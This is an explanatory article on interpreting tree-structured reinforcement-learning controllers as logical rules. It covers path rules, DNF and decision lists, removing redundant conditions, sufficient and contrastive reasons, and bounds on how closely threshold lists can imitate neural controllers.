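# Reading tree-structured controllers as logical rules

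## Controllers, decision trees and logical formulas

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. When the tests compare measurements of a system with fixed numbers, and the decision is what to do to that system next, the tree is a controller. It is also a set of logical rules, one for each route through the chart. Researchers were using such trees to fly simulated aircraft by 1992. Interest grew again around 2018, when neural networks had become the usual controllers in reinforcement learning research. These networks are hard to read because they compute each action from thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a single weight means little by itself. Whether a tree fitted to the same task provides the missing explanation depends on what exactly the tree represents.

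### The cart and the pole

Cart-pole is a standard practice problem for controllers. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents a version in which a pole is hinged on top of a cart that slides along a frictionless track. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how fast it is tipping). Each of these four numbers is a state feature, a measured quantity that a controller can test. The controller has two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force.

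A controller is a function from the current state to an action, here one of the two pushes. It runs at every time step. Papers on reinforcement learning call it a policy. Some controllers output a probability for each action instead of a single choice, and some receive only partial information about the state, called an observation, as Saulières notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

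An episode of cart-pole begins with all four features at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from upright, when the cart's centre is more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. Each step gives a reward of 1. The return is the total reward over the episode, so in cart-pole it equals the number of steps and is at most 500. In many other tasks, later rewards count for less, and the sum is called a discounted return. Reinforcement learning searches for a controller with a high return by trial and error. The learning program runs a controller, records the rewards, and adjusts the controller to make actions with better results more likely.

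A push to the right tips the pole to the left, so each action helps to determine the next state, which in turn determines the next action. The controller and the cart form a closed loop. Changing the action in one state may therefore lead to states that the loop never reached before. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on optimising tree controllers, concludes that one cannot simply fit the best tree to a fixed table of states and actions, because the tree affects which states come up.

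### From tree to formula

Here is a small tree for cart-pole, invented for illustration, which may not balance the pole for long. Positive numbers mean the pole is leaning or swinging to the right. Angles are in radians, so 0.05 is a little under three degrees.

```
pole angle > 0.05?
    yes: push right
    no:  angular velocity > 0?
             yes: push right
             no:  push left
```

The top test is the root, and the three endings are leaves. The controller picks the action for a state by starting at the root and following the answers down to a leaf. Every state follows exactly one path, so the leaves divide the state space into non-overlapping regions, each with its own action. Both tests in this tree are axis-aligned, so each compares one feature with a threshold. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, for example the angle plus half the angular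 velocity.

Rewriting the tree requires little logic, and *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) covers nearly all of it. Let A stand for "the pole angle is above 0.05" and B for "the angular velocity is above 0". Each is either true or false in a given state. A literal is such a statement or its negation, so A and NOT A are both literals. An AND of literals, which Rivest calls a term, is true when all of them are true. An OR is true when at least one of its parts is true. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms.

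A path rule joins all the tests on the way to one leaf with AND and takes that leaf's action as its conclusion. The cart-pole tree has three:

- if A, push right
- if NOT A AND B, push right
- if NOT A AND NOT B, push left

Collecting the conditions that lead to the same action turns the tree into a formula. Here, the controller pushes right exactly when A OR (NOT A AND B) is true. This formula is a DNF with one term for each "push right" leaf, which is Rivest's general construction. Rivest's trees have only the labels 0 and 1 at their leaves, so a controller with five actions needs five formulas, one per action, and exactly one of them is true in any state. The formulas and the tree give the same action in every state.

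A tree can also be rewritten as a decision list, an ordered set of rules in which the first rule that applies decides and the last rule always applies. The cart-pole tree becomes "if A, push right; otherwise, if B, push right; otherwise, push left." The second rule no longer needs its NOT A, because it is reached only when A is false. This keeps lists short, but it also means that a rule can't be read without the ones before it. The last rule, read alone, would mean always push left. Rivest compares a decision list to a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early. Lists are also more expressive than trees, because any tree of depth *k* has an equivalent decision list whose terms contain at most *k* literals, while some lists of that kind have no equivalent tree of depth *k*.

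Unlike Rivest's variables, which can take any combination of values, the threshold tests in these formulas can constrain each other. For example, an angle above 0.10 is also above 0.05. Two formulas that are not equivalent in propositional logic may therefore describe the same controller.

### What "neuro-symbolic" covers

Much of the work on such rules is called neuro-symbolic AI. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) complain that the field has no generally accepted formal definition. They point out that the computer scientist Henry Kautz has described six ways of combining neural networks with symbols, but they prefer a strict definition that requires a system to integrate neural learning with logical reasoning. The finished cart-pole tree would hardly qualify, since it contains no neural network.

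For controllers, the broad sense is more useful, and it covers methods that join a learned network to explicit rules. The network may be the model that a tree imitates, it may turn camera images into the features that the rules test, or its own layers may translate into rules. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) is an example of the last kind and builds a network from layers that behave like ANDs and ORs. The paper uses "symbolic" only for logical rules, not for controllers written as programs.

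Combining rules with neural networks is awkward because a rule switches abruptly at its threshold, whereas the standard way of training networks depends on small changes in the weights having small, smooth effects. Graf and Emami (2024) met this problem in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* when they trained controllers for heating and cooling in simulated buildings. Ordinary building controls are already rules of the kind "if the temperature is above 20 °C, turn on the air conditioner". Softening these rules can make them trainable, but, as Graf and Emami put it, "the more learnable, the less interpretable".

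When a neural network supplies the features, a rule may not mean what it appears to mean. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation drawn from the explicit rules is faithful to those rules but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. In its example, a driving system must stop for both red lights and pedestrians. Because both require the same action, the network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. The rule "stop at a red light" then also covers pedestrians, which a reader could not tell from the rule. The error surfaces only when someone reuses the labels for an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people. Cart-pole avoids this problem because its features are physical measurements.

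### Three trees that look alike

The top rule of the small cart-pole tree is "if the pole angle is above 0.05, push right". Without knowing where the tree came from, a reader could take this rule as a claim about any of three different things.

When the tree is itself the controller, the rule is exactly true of every state that meets its condition, because nothing else computes the actions. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) describes controllers of this kind for a flight simulator, and *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) gives the details. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. A standard tree-learning program used the logs to make separate trees for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps in each of seven stages of the flight. Another program converted the trees into if-statements in C, which flew the aircraft.

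Even here, a rule specifies actions but not their results. One pilot's take-off rule amounts to pulling the nose up, once the plane has any airspeed, until the elevation reading passes 4. The rule accurately described the tree's output, but in flight the reading usually reached 11. This happened because the designers had put a delay between the rules and the controls to mimic human reaction time, and the nose kept rising during the delay.

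The tree may instead be a student that imitates a neural controller, the teacher, which stays in use. A rule read from the student is certain to hold only for the student, and it holds for the teacher to the extent that the two agree. The usual measure of agreement is fidelity, the share of states, under a stated distribution, on which student and teacher choose the same action. The distribution matters because high fidelity on the states the teacher normally visits is weak evidence that the two agree in a state it has never visited.

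In an early study, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik fitted trees to networks that classify data, and measured fidelity between 85.7 and 95.9 per cent on four data sets. At the lowest fidelity, the tree and the network disagreed on one example in seven. Disagreements do more harm when the network is a controller, because it runs in a closed loop and a few disagreements in the wrong states can ruin an episode. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, compared several kinds of imitating tree on tasks that included cart-pole. They note that perfect fidelity guarantees the same return, but in their experiments approximate fidelity did not guarantee even a similar one.

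If the engineers replace the network with the student tree, the tree's rules describe the new controller exactly. The tree's fidelity to the network then no longer affects what the rules mean, and what matters is whether the tree achieves a good return. The flight-simulator trees described the autopilot's commands exactly, although they only approximated how the pilots flew.

Finally, the tree may describe one neuron inside a neural controller. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) recorded the state and the responses of individual neurons while a network ran, then fitted a tree for each neuron to predict its response from the state. Each leaf holds a level of response instead of an action, so a rule might be "when the pole angle is above 0.05, this neuron's response is about 0.8". This rule approximately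 describes an internal signal. It doesn't determine which push the controller chooses, because that also depends on the other neurons and on the weights connecting them all to the output, which the tree doesn't include.

### Why people want the rules

The most common motive is inspection. Craven and Shavlik argued that designers and users must understand how a learned system reaches its decisions if they are to trust it, and that a readable model may reveal unnoticed relationships in the data. *SPOT* argues for using the tree itself as the controller, because after-the-fact explanations of a network can be incomplete or misleading. But a tree is readable only while it is small. Bain and Sammut admit that the rule sets from the flight simulator were often large and hard to understand. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, still find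 that trees made from trained controllers are often too complex for people to follow.

Other people want to edit the rules. They can change one rule and leave the rest alone, which is close to impossible with a network's weights. For controllers that output a single definite action, Baugh and colleagues extract the rules from a network, let a person alter them, and load the result back into the network, so the edited controller still runs at a network's speed. They describe the extracted rules as "close approximations" of the learned model, so the edited network may differ from the original in more than the edited rule.

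The third motive is proof. A tree's action is constant within each leaf's region, so a proof that the pole never falls can go through a finite list of cases. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER for this purpose. The method trains a tree to imitate a network, then uses the tree in the network's place. The paper describes its trees, which have under 1,000 nodes, as relatively small. That is reasonable for a program that checks cases, but not for a person who has to read several hundred path rules. A tree that is small enough for automated proof may therefore still be too large for a person to inspect.

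### From rule extraction to tree controllers

Researchers have tried to extract rules from trained networks since at least 1988. Many early methods treated each hidden unit as a simple on-off threshold, and Craven and Shavlik found that such methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. Their own algorithm, TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, queried the network as a black box and grew a tree from its outputs. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) classifies this approach as "pedagogical" extraction, as opposed to "decompositional" extraction, which uses the network's internal structure. Interest then faded because, according to *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), searches through combinations of conditions could not cope with the size of newer networks. Learning trees for control was also difficult. When Bastani and colleagues tried an existing method for learning tree controllers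 by reinforcement learning, it failed even on cart-pole, so in 2018 they trained trees to imitate a trained network instead. In the same year, Liu and colleagues extracted trees from networks that estimate a Q function, the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state.

Trees are now the most common readable form for a learned controller. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 88 works that produce some kind of interpretable controller. Of these, 27 produce trees and 14 produce sets of rules, together nearly half. A stricter count would be lower, since interpretability was not a goal in four of the tree papers, and four of the rule papers use fuzzy rules, whose conditions hold to a degree instead of being true or false.

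Of the 14 rule-based works, 12 learn the rules directly as the controller, whereas 17 of the 27 tree-based works fit the tree to an existing controller. So for most trees in these works, a reader has to find out whether the original controller is still running before they can tell what a rule describes.

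## Writing a tree as a formula and removing redundant conditions

The same mechanical procedure turns any tree-structured controller into rules. The procedure is exact, but the rules often contain conditions that have no effect on the action. A reader who assumes that every condition matters will be wrong about what the controller responds to.

### One rule per leaf

Write θ for the angle of the pole in cart-pole and ω for its angular velocity, both positive to the right. Here is another invented tree:

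```
θ > 0?
    no:  ω > 0.5?
             yes: push right
             no:  push left
    yes: ω > −0.5?
             yes: push right
             no:  push left
```

When the pole leans left or stands upright, the controller pushes right only if the pole is swinging right faster than 0.5. When the pole leans right, the controller pushes right unless the pole is swinging left at 0.5 or more.

Each leaf again gives one path rule, with a test negated wherever the answer was no. If a path tests the same feature twice, merge the two results into one range, so that ω ≤ 0.5 AND ω > −0.5 becomes −0.5 < ω ≤ 0.5. This tree has four path rules:

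- if θ ≤ 0 AND ω > 0.5, push right
- if θ ≤ 0 AND ω ≤ 0.5, push left
- if θ > 0 AND ω > −0.5, push right
- if θ > 0 AND ω ≤ −0.5, push left

Joining the conditions of the two "push right" leaves with OR gives the formula for pushing right:

(θ ≤ 0 AND ω > 0.5) OR (θ > 0 AND ω > −0.5).

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) builds one such formula for each of a tree's two outputs. *Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (2025) treats the same rules as a logic program, in which a conclusion holds whenever all the conditions of one of its rules hold.

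The path rules cover every state because each test has a yes branch and a no branch, so every state reaches a leaf. They never conflict because any two paths run together from the root until some test separates them. One path rule then requires that test to be true and the other requires it to be false, so no state satisfies both. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, state these properties as explicit assumptions because some published trees violate them. They cite tree-learning programs that produce paths no state can follow, and trees with dead ends, where some inputs match no path. Yes-or-no threshold tests rule out dead ends but still allow impossible paths, for instance when a tree tests whether ω > −0.5 after establishing that ω > 0.5. Such paths are easy to find and delete.

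### Thresholds are not independent symbols

The formula for pushing right has a shorter equivalent:

ω > 0.5 OR (θ > 0 AND ω > −0.5).

The condition θ ≤ 0 has gone from the first part. This is safe because a state with θ > 0 and ω > 0.5 also has ω > −0.5, so the tree pushes right there anyway. Setting out the actions by range makes this easy to see:

| Angular velocity | θ ≤ 0 | θ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
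| ω ≤ −0.5 | left | left |
| −0.5 < ω ≤ 0.5 | left | right |
| ω > 0.5 | right | right |

The angle matters only in the middle row.

If A stands for θ > 0, B for ω > 0.5 and C for ω > −0.5, the formula becomes (NOT A AND B) OR (A AND C). Shortening NOT A AND B to B is not valid in propositional logic, because when A and B are true and C is false, the shortened formula is true and the original is false. A truth table for A, B and C includes this case, even though an angular velocity cannot be both above 0.5 and at most −0.5.

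Even so, it is common to treat each threshold as a separate symbol. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) assigns a Boolean variable to each test in the tree. McTavish and colleagues convert numeric features into Boolean ones and simplify the formula with a truth table covering all combinations. They note elsewhere that anyone under 5 is also under 8, but they use this only to save memory in a different algorithm.

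One remedy is to divide each feature's range into intervals at its thresholds, so that a feature with *n* thresholds has *n* + 1 possible values. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) does this for a tree that classifies irises and compares petal width with 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7. If the three comparisons were treated as unrelated symbols, they would have eight combinations of truth values, but only four can occur, one for each interval. Another remedy is to keep the symbols and add "B implies C" as a constraint, which one of the methods of Izza and colleagues allows.

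### The shortest formula

The standard method for finding a shortest DNF is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm from the 1950s, which McTavish and colleagues apply to trees. It first lists all prime implicants. A prime implicant of "push right" is an AND of conditions that guarantees a push to the right, but no longer does so if any one condition is removed. The algorithm then selects the smallest set of prime implicants that covers every case where the tree pushes right. The full list of prime implicants is the Blake canonical form.

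In the symbols A, B and C, the cart-pole tree has three prime implicants for pushing right: NOT A AND B, A AND C, and B AND C. The algorithm discards B AND C because the other two already cover every case. But B AND C stands for ω > 0.5 AND ω > −0.5, which is just ω > 0.5, the simplest true rule about the controller. The algorithm treats this rule as redundant because it uses only the symbols, not the numbers behind them.

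Finding a shortest DNF can also take a lot of computation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, note that the general problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that theorists believe contains problems harder than the NP-complete ones. They prove that some trees have exponentially many prime implicants relative to their size, and report that the algorithm handles a few tens of variables at most. McTavish and colleagues had already argued that a tree with few leaves has few variables, which keeps the computation small. This is a fair answer for the small trees that people actually read, but it does not help with a controller of several hundred nodes.

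Most readers don't need the shortest formula. Translating the tree directly already gives a DNF with no more terms than the tree has leaves, and removing redundant conditions from each term is much easier than finding the shortest formula. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that polynomial-time algorithms can replace the minimal formula in every use McTavish and colleagues had for it, including checking whether two trees always give the same output.

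### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Identifying redundant conditions requires a definition of what an action depends on. A sufficient reason for an action in a given state is a set of features whose current values guarantee that action, whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. Other papers call this an abductive explanation or a PI-explanation. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) contrasts it with the "direct reason", which is the path through the tree. The path also guarantees the action, but it may include unnecessary conditions.

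A contrastive reason explains why the controller did not take a different action. It is a minimal set of features that could change the action if their values changed while all the others stayed fixed.

When θ is −0.1 and ω is 0.8, the example controller pushes right. The value of ω is a sufficient reason by itself. It is also the only contrastive reason, because lowering ω could make the controller push left, but changing θ alone could not. When θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.2, the controller again pushes right, but the sufficient reason consists of both features. There are two contrastive reasons, θ alone and ω alone, because changing either one could reverse the push.

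The two kinds of reason determine each other. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason, and the minimal sets with that property are exactly the sufficient reasons. If a supposed sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive reason, the features in that contrastive reason could still vary and change the action.

A state can have many sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji describe an admissions classifier and an applicant, Luna, who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before, and comes from a rich hometown. Any one of four sets of three of these facts is sufficient for admission. All four sets include the hometown, so Luna would have been rejected if only her hometown had been different, and they call the decision biased. An engineer could use the same method to check whether a controller's action depends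 on a sensor that it should ignore.

For reading rules, it helps to define reasons for a whole path instead of a single state. Izza and colleagues use the path's ranges in place of the state's exact values, so the reason becomes "ω > 0.5" instead of "ω = 0.8". They state that the reasons for a path correspond one to one with those for any state that follows it, if both use only features tested on the path. This holds when each feature has two values, but it can fail with thresholds. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.8, the example tree follows the path θ > 0 AND ω > −0.5. The exact value of ω guarantees a push to the right, but the range ω > −0.5 does not. The angle is therefore irrelevant in that state, but the rule for the path still needs the condition on the angle.

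### Dropping conditions from a path

Izza and colleagues give a procedure that shortens a path rule one feature at a time:

1. Choose a feature on the path and ignore the path's conditions on it.
2. Walk down the tree again from the root. At each test, follow every branch that is compatible with the remaining conditions, which means both branches if the test concerns an ignored feature.
3. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different action, restore the feature's conditions. Otherwise leave them out for good.
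4. Go on to the next feature.

If we ignore θ in the rule "if θ ≤ 0 AND ω > 0.5, push right", the walk follows both branches at the root. On the θ ≤ 0 side, ω > 0.5 leads to "push right". On the other side the test is ω > −0.5, which every value above 0.5 passes, so the walk reaches only "push right" there too. The condition on θ is therefore redundant. If we ignored ω as well, the walk could also reach "push left", so the condition on ω stays and the rule becomes "if ω > 0.5, push right". Comparing the ranges shows that ω > 0.5 implies ω > −0.5, a fact the truth table left out.

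Removing the redundant conditions from one path takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. It is this fast because the tree already lists every place where a different action could occur, as its other leaves, and the procedure only has to rule them out. A neural network has no such list, and finding a sufficient reason is computationally hard for several other kinds of classifier.

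The contrastive reasons for a path can also be read directly from the leaves. For each leaf with a different action, the path's features whose ranges do not overlap with those on the path to that leaf form a candidate set. The contrastive reasons are the candidate sets that do not contain a smaller one. Each such leaf therefore contributes at most one contrastive reason, whereas the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

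The procedure's result can depend on the order in which it considers the features. No further feature can be removed from the final rule, but a different order might have produced a shorter one, and finding the shortest is NP-hard. The procedure also keeps or drops each feature as a whole. Suppose the cart-pole tree had tested ω first and θ only in the middle range. One path rule would then be "if −0.5 < ω ≤ 0.5 AND θ > 0, push right". The upper limit on ω is redundant because the controller also pushes right above 0.5, but the procedure keeps both limits because it cannot drop ω altogether. Izza and colleagues leave this kind of widening to future work, although the same walk would remove the upper limit if it ignored single tests instead of whole features.

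The method covers only axis-aligned tests, for which comparing two intervals shows whether a branch is compatible with the remaining conditions. An oblique test combines several features, so the same check requires solving a small linear program.

### Redundancy in the best possible trees

Izza and colleagues prove that, for some functions, even a better tree-learning program cannot eliminate redundant conditions. For example, suppose a controller must brake if any of ten sensors detects an obstacle. Whichever sensor the tree tests first, a "yes" leads to a leaf and a "no" leaves the same problem with nine sensors. Every correct tree without pointless tests is therefore a chain, and its longest braking path reads "sensors one to nine detect nothing AND sensor ten detects an obstacle". The last condition is sufficient for braking, so the other nine are redundant. With *m* sensors, tested in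 any order, this path is *m* times as long as its sufficient reason.

The redundant conditions arise because a tree's paths can't overlap. Sensor ten and sensor three can both be reasons to brake in the same state, but each state must lead to only one leaf, so the tree needs extra conditions to determine which one. A tree is free of redundancy only if every path is a prime implicant. These prime implicants must then divide up the states without overlap, and Izza and colleagues argue that few functions allow this.

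### How often it happens

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) measured redundancy in trees learned from 80 public data sets by two programs. One, Interpretable AI, was limited to trees of depth 6, and the other, the older ITI, grew deeper trees. In the Interpretable AI trees, an average of 32.1 per cent of paths contained at least one redundant condition, and these paths covered an average of 20.1 per cent of all possible inputs. In the ITI trees, the averages were 46.9 and 37.7 per cent.

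These averages conceal a wide spread, as some of the 30 data sets that the paper reports in detail show:

| Data set | Program | Paths | Redundant paths | Inputs they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | Interpretable AI | 22 | 86% | 89% |
| mushroom | Interpretable AI | 20 | 80% | 44% |
| pendigits | Interpretable AI | 61 | 0% | 0% |
| pendigits | ITI | 469 | 25% | 86% |
| spambase | ITI | 72 | 76% | 98% |
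| letter | ITI | 2,429 | 6% | 7% |

A tree's size is a poor predictor of its redundancy. The largest tree in the table has almost none, while one of the smallest has a lot. The share of redundant paths can also understate how many inputs follow them. In the ITI tree for pendigits, a quarter of the paths are redundant, but they cover most of the inputs.

The later paper found redundant conditions in all 24 example trees it took from textbooks, surveys and similar works, affecting between 11 and 80 per cent of each tree's paths. It also found them in 55 to 75 per cent of the paths in four trees from OSDT and GOSDT, programs that search for the best small tree with readability in mind. One path in an OSDT tree for noughts and crosses tests five squares when two are enough.

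Paths in some very deep trees look even more redundant. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, a path with 40 tests had sufficient reasons of only five or six features. Part of this gap arises because, as Izza and colleagues mention, ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path, so the 40 tests involve fewer than 40 features.

They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that people should not read raw paths as explanations. Removing the redundant conditions took 0.025 to 5.4 seconds per tree. The tasks were all classification, so redundancy rates may differ for controllers. Still, the angle is redundant in two of the four path rules in the small cart-pole tree.

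### What rules and lists lose

Shortened rules never give conflicting actions, because each one applies only in states where the tree takes that rule's action, but they can overlap. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.8, both "if ω > 0.5, push right" and "if θ > 0 AND ω > −0.5, push right" apply. If an engineer changes the first rule to "push left", the two rules conflict in that state, and the controller needs a way to choose between them. Changing the action of an original path rule could not cause this, since no other rule applies to its states.

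The formula also drops the order of the tests, which can help when a feature value is missing. If the angle sensor fails, the cart-pole tree cannot get past its root, but the shortened formula still gives "push right" whenever ω is above 0.5. McTavish and colleagues deleted half of all feature values at random in four data sets, and their formulas could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree's path.

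Size is a more serious problem, because a tree stores each test once, while separate path rules repeat it for every leaf below it. The chain for the ten braking sensors has 10 tests, but its 11 path rules contain 65 conditions. Removing redundant conditions leaves 20, with one in each braking rule and ten in the rule that permits driving on. In a full tree of depth 6, the 63 tests become 384 conditions, and few of these may be redundant. In the worst case, the total length of the path rules grows with the square of the number of nodes.

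A decision list avoids the repetition. The braking controller needs only 10 conditions as a list, "if sensor one detects an obstacle, brake; otherwise, if sensor two does, brake", and so on, ending with "otherwise, drive on". The saving comes from the negations that each rule leaves unwritten. As a list, the cart-pole controller is:

- if ω > 0.5, push right
- otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.5, push left
- otherwise, if θ > 0, push right
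- otherwise, push left

Written out in full, the third rule is "if −0.5 < ω ≤ 0.5 AND θ > 0, push right".

Here the hidden part is easy to restore, because each earlier rule has a single condition. Negating a rule with two conditions gives a choice, since NOT (A AND B) means NOT A OR NOT B. Suppose a vehicle has ten pairs of sensors and brakes if both sensors in any pair detect an obstacle. A rule list for this controller has ten rules of two conditions each and a final "otherwise, drive on". In the DNF of that last rule, each term requires one particular sensor in every pair to detect nothing. This gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, terms, and no shorter DNF exists. A tree for the same controller therefore needs at least 1,024 leaves for driving on. The list is much shorter, but the reader has to work out when its last rule applies.

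## Choosing the tests from which rules are built

Rewriting a tree or shortening its rules does not change the tests. If two states have the same result on every test, any rule built from those tests applies to both or to neither. The tests also limit what a reader can learn from the rules. Anyone who knows that ω is the speed at which the pole tips can understand "If ω > 0.5, push right". The rule "If f₇ > 0.5, push right" may be just as exact, but a reader can't interpret it until somebody works out what f₇ measures.

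### One feature or a weighted sum

Axis-aligned tests are the easiest to read. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a cart-pole tree with four paths, one of which simplifies to "if the pole is leaning left and turning left, push left". The drawback is that the trees can grow large. The same paper describes its tree for a harder task, in which the controller must first swing the pole up, as "possibly too large to interpret exactly".

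Trees often grow larger because the right action depends on two features together. Suppose ω is in radians per second and a controller should push right whenever θ + 0.5ω > 0. This sum is the angle the pole would reach in half a second at its present speed. One oblique test can express this rule, while an axis-aligned tree has to approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase of separate thresholds on θ and ω.

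An oblique test, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, is rarely easy to interpret. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that an axis-aligned test is an oblique test with only one non-zero weight, and considers both kinds readable in shallow trees. Its features suit oblique tests because they are all proportions of bridge elements in a given condition. A weighted sum of the 17 positions and speeds in Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, is rarely as easy to interpret. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) judges axis-aligned trees much easier to read than soft trees. But soft trees send every input down both branches as well as using weighted sums, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the sums.

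Good oblique tests are also harder to find, because there can be many more splits to consider. For *n* recorded states and *m* features, *CART-ELC* (2025) gives an upper limit of 2^*m* × C(*n*, *m*) distinct oblique splits, where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* states from *n*. With 1,000 states and four features, this limit is about 660 billion, compared with fewer than 4,000 axis-aligned splits.

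In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) search only a sample of these planes. Their program first reduces the states to the few directions in which they vary most. It then draws planes through randomly chosen states and keeps the one that lets linear formulas on its two sides best fit the teacher's actions. If the fit is still poor, an evolutionary search adjusts the plane. On eight of nine control tasks, the resulting models were much smaller than ordinary trees and performed at least as well. The oblique tests explain only part of this improvement, because these models also have linear formulas at their leaves, where the ordinary trees have constants. The evidence that people can read these models is thin, since it consists of model size and scores from six language models.

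### How fine the staircase must be

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works out how closely a list of threshold rules can imitate a teacher network. For each feature, B − 1 thresholds divide the range into B intervals that each hold an equal share of the states the teacher visits. With *d* features, the thresholds cut the state space into B^*d* cells. Every threshold test has the same answer throughout a cell, so a rule list must choose one action for the whole cell. But a rule with a lower and an upper limit on each feature can pick out a single cell, so a long enough list can assign any action to each cell.

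For a two-dimensional picture, take features x and y, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a teacher that pushes right when x + y ≥ 1. With B = 4, the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and they make a square of 16 cells. The teacher's boundary runs diagonally from the top left corner to the bottom right and cuts four cells in half. The other twelve lie wholly on one side, so a list can get them right. In a cut cell, either action is wrong in half of the cell. If the list pushes left in all four, its boundary climbs in steps just above the diagonal:

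- if x ≥ 0.25 AND y ≥ 0.75, push right
- otherwise, if x ≥ 0.5 AND y ≥ 0.5, push right
- otherwise, if x ≥ 0.75 AND y ≥ 0.25, push right
- otherwise, push left

The errors fill half the area of 4 of the 16 cells, which is one eighth of the square. With B = 8, the diagonal cuts 8 of the 64 cells, and the errors shrink to one sixteenth. In general, they fill 1/(2B) of the square. The values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are only where the grid lines fall, though a reader could easily mistake them for values at which the teacher changes its behaviour.

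The theorem extends this to curved boundaries and any number of features. The best list disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction CρP/B of the states the teacher visits. Here P is the area of the boundary between the teacher's actions, ρ is the highest density of visited states, and C is a constant that depends on the number of features and on how evenly the states are spread. The proof gives each cell the teacher's most common action there, so errors occur only in cells that the boundary crosses. These cells lie in a band around the boundary whose thickness is proportional to 1/B, and the share of states in the band also shrinks in proportion to 1/B.

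The theorem assumes that the boundary has a finite area and that the visited states have a bounded density over a convex region. Each feature's density must also stay above some positive minimum. The paper asserts that its test tasks meet these conditions, but at least two do not. One is Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing its tip up. Its six features include the sine and cosine of each joint angle. Each sine-cosine pair lies on a circle, so the states lie on a four-dimensional surface and have no density in six dimensions. The other is LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, which has some yes-or-no features. The theorem can still serve as a guide for these tasks, but its guarantee does not apply to them.

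A matching lower bound shows that no list over the same thresholds can beat the 1/B rate when the boundary is oblique. The bound holds for states spread evenly over a *d*-dimensional cube and a flat boundary that depends on at least two features. Such a boundary crosses on the order of B^(*d*−1) cells, each with volume 1/B^*d*. In a fixed fraction of these cells, a sizeable piece lies on each side of the boundary, so either action is wrong in at least a fixed share of the cell. The total disagreement is therefore at least on the order of 1/B. Halving it means doubling B, which multiplies the number of crossed cells by about 8 with four features and by about 128 with eight.

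Garrido-Merchán checked both rates numerically on an oblique boundary. The table gives the power of B with which each quantity grows or shrinks:

| Features | Disagreement, predicted | Disagreement, measured | Crossed cells, predicted | Crossed cells, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −0.995 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.060 | 2 | 2.011 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.045 | 3 | 2.909 |

The paper's abstract presents B^(*d*−1) as a minimum number of rules, but the proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many cells. Suppose the teacher in the square also receives a third feature, z, that doesn't affect its output. With B = 4, the boundary crosses 16 cells instead of four. This case meets the conditions of the lower bound, but the four-rule list above still does as well as any list can, because its rules don't test z.

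The count carries over to some formulas. If all *d* features have equal weight, an unordered DNF needs on the order of B^(*d*−1) terms, because any box containing two corners of the staircase would also contain cells on the wrong side. The paper does not prove a similar result for ordered lists, and it explicitly does not claim one for the lists its own program produces.

### Threshold lists on three control tasks

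The theorem concerns the best possible list, which a program may not find. Garrido-Merchán trained networks on three tasks and built a list from each by adding one rule at a time, using states that either the network or the list had visited. The table shows the coarsest and finest settings, plus one more for cart-pole:

| Task | Features | B | Rules (approx.) | List's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
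| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 | 9 | 210 | 489.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3 | 34 | 473.3 | 489.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 12 | 120 | 479.6 | 489.8 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 2 | 12 | −87.2 | −84.3 |
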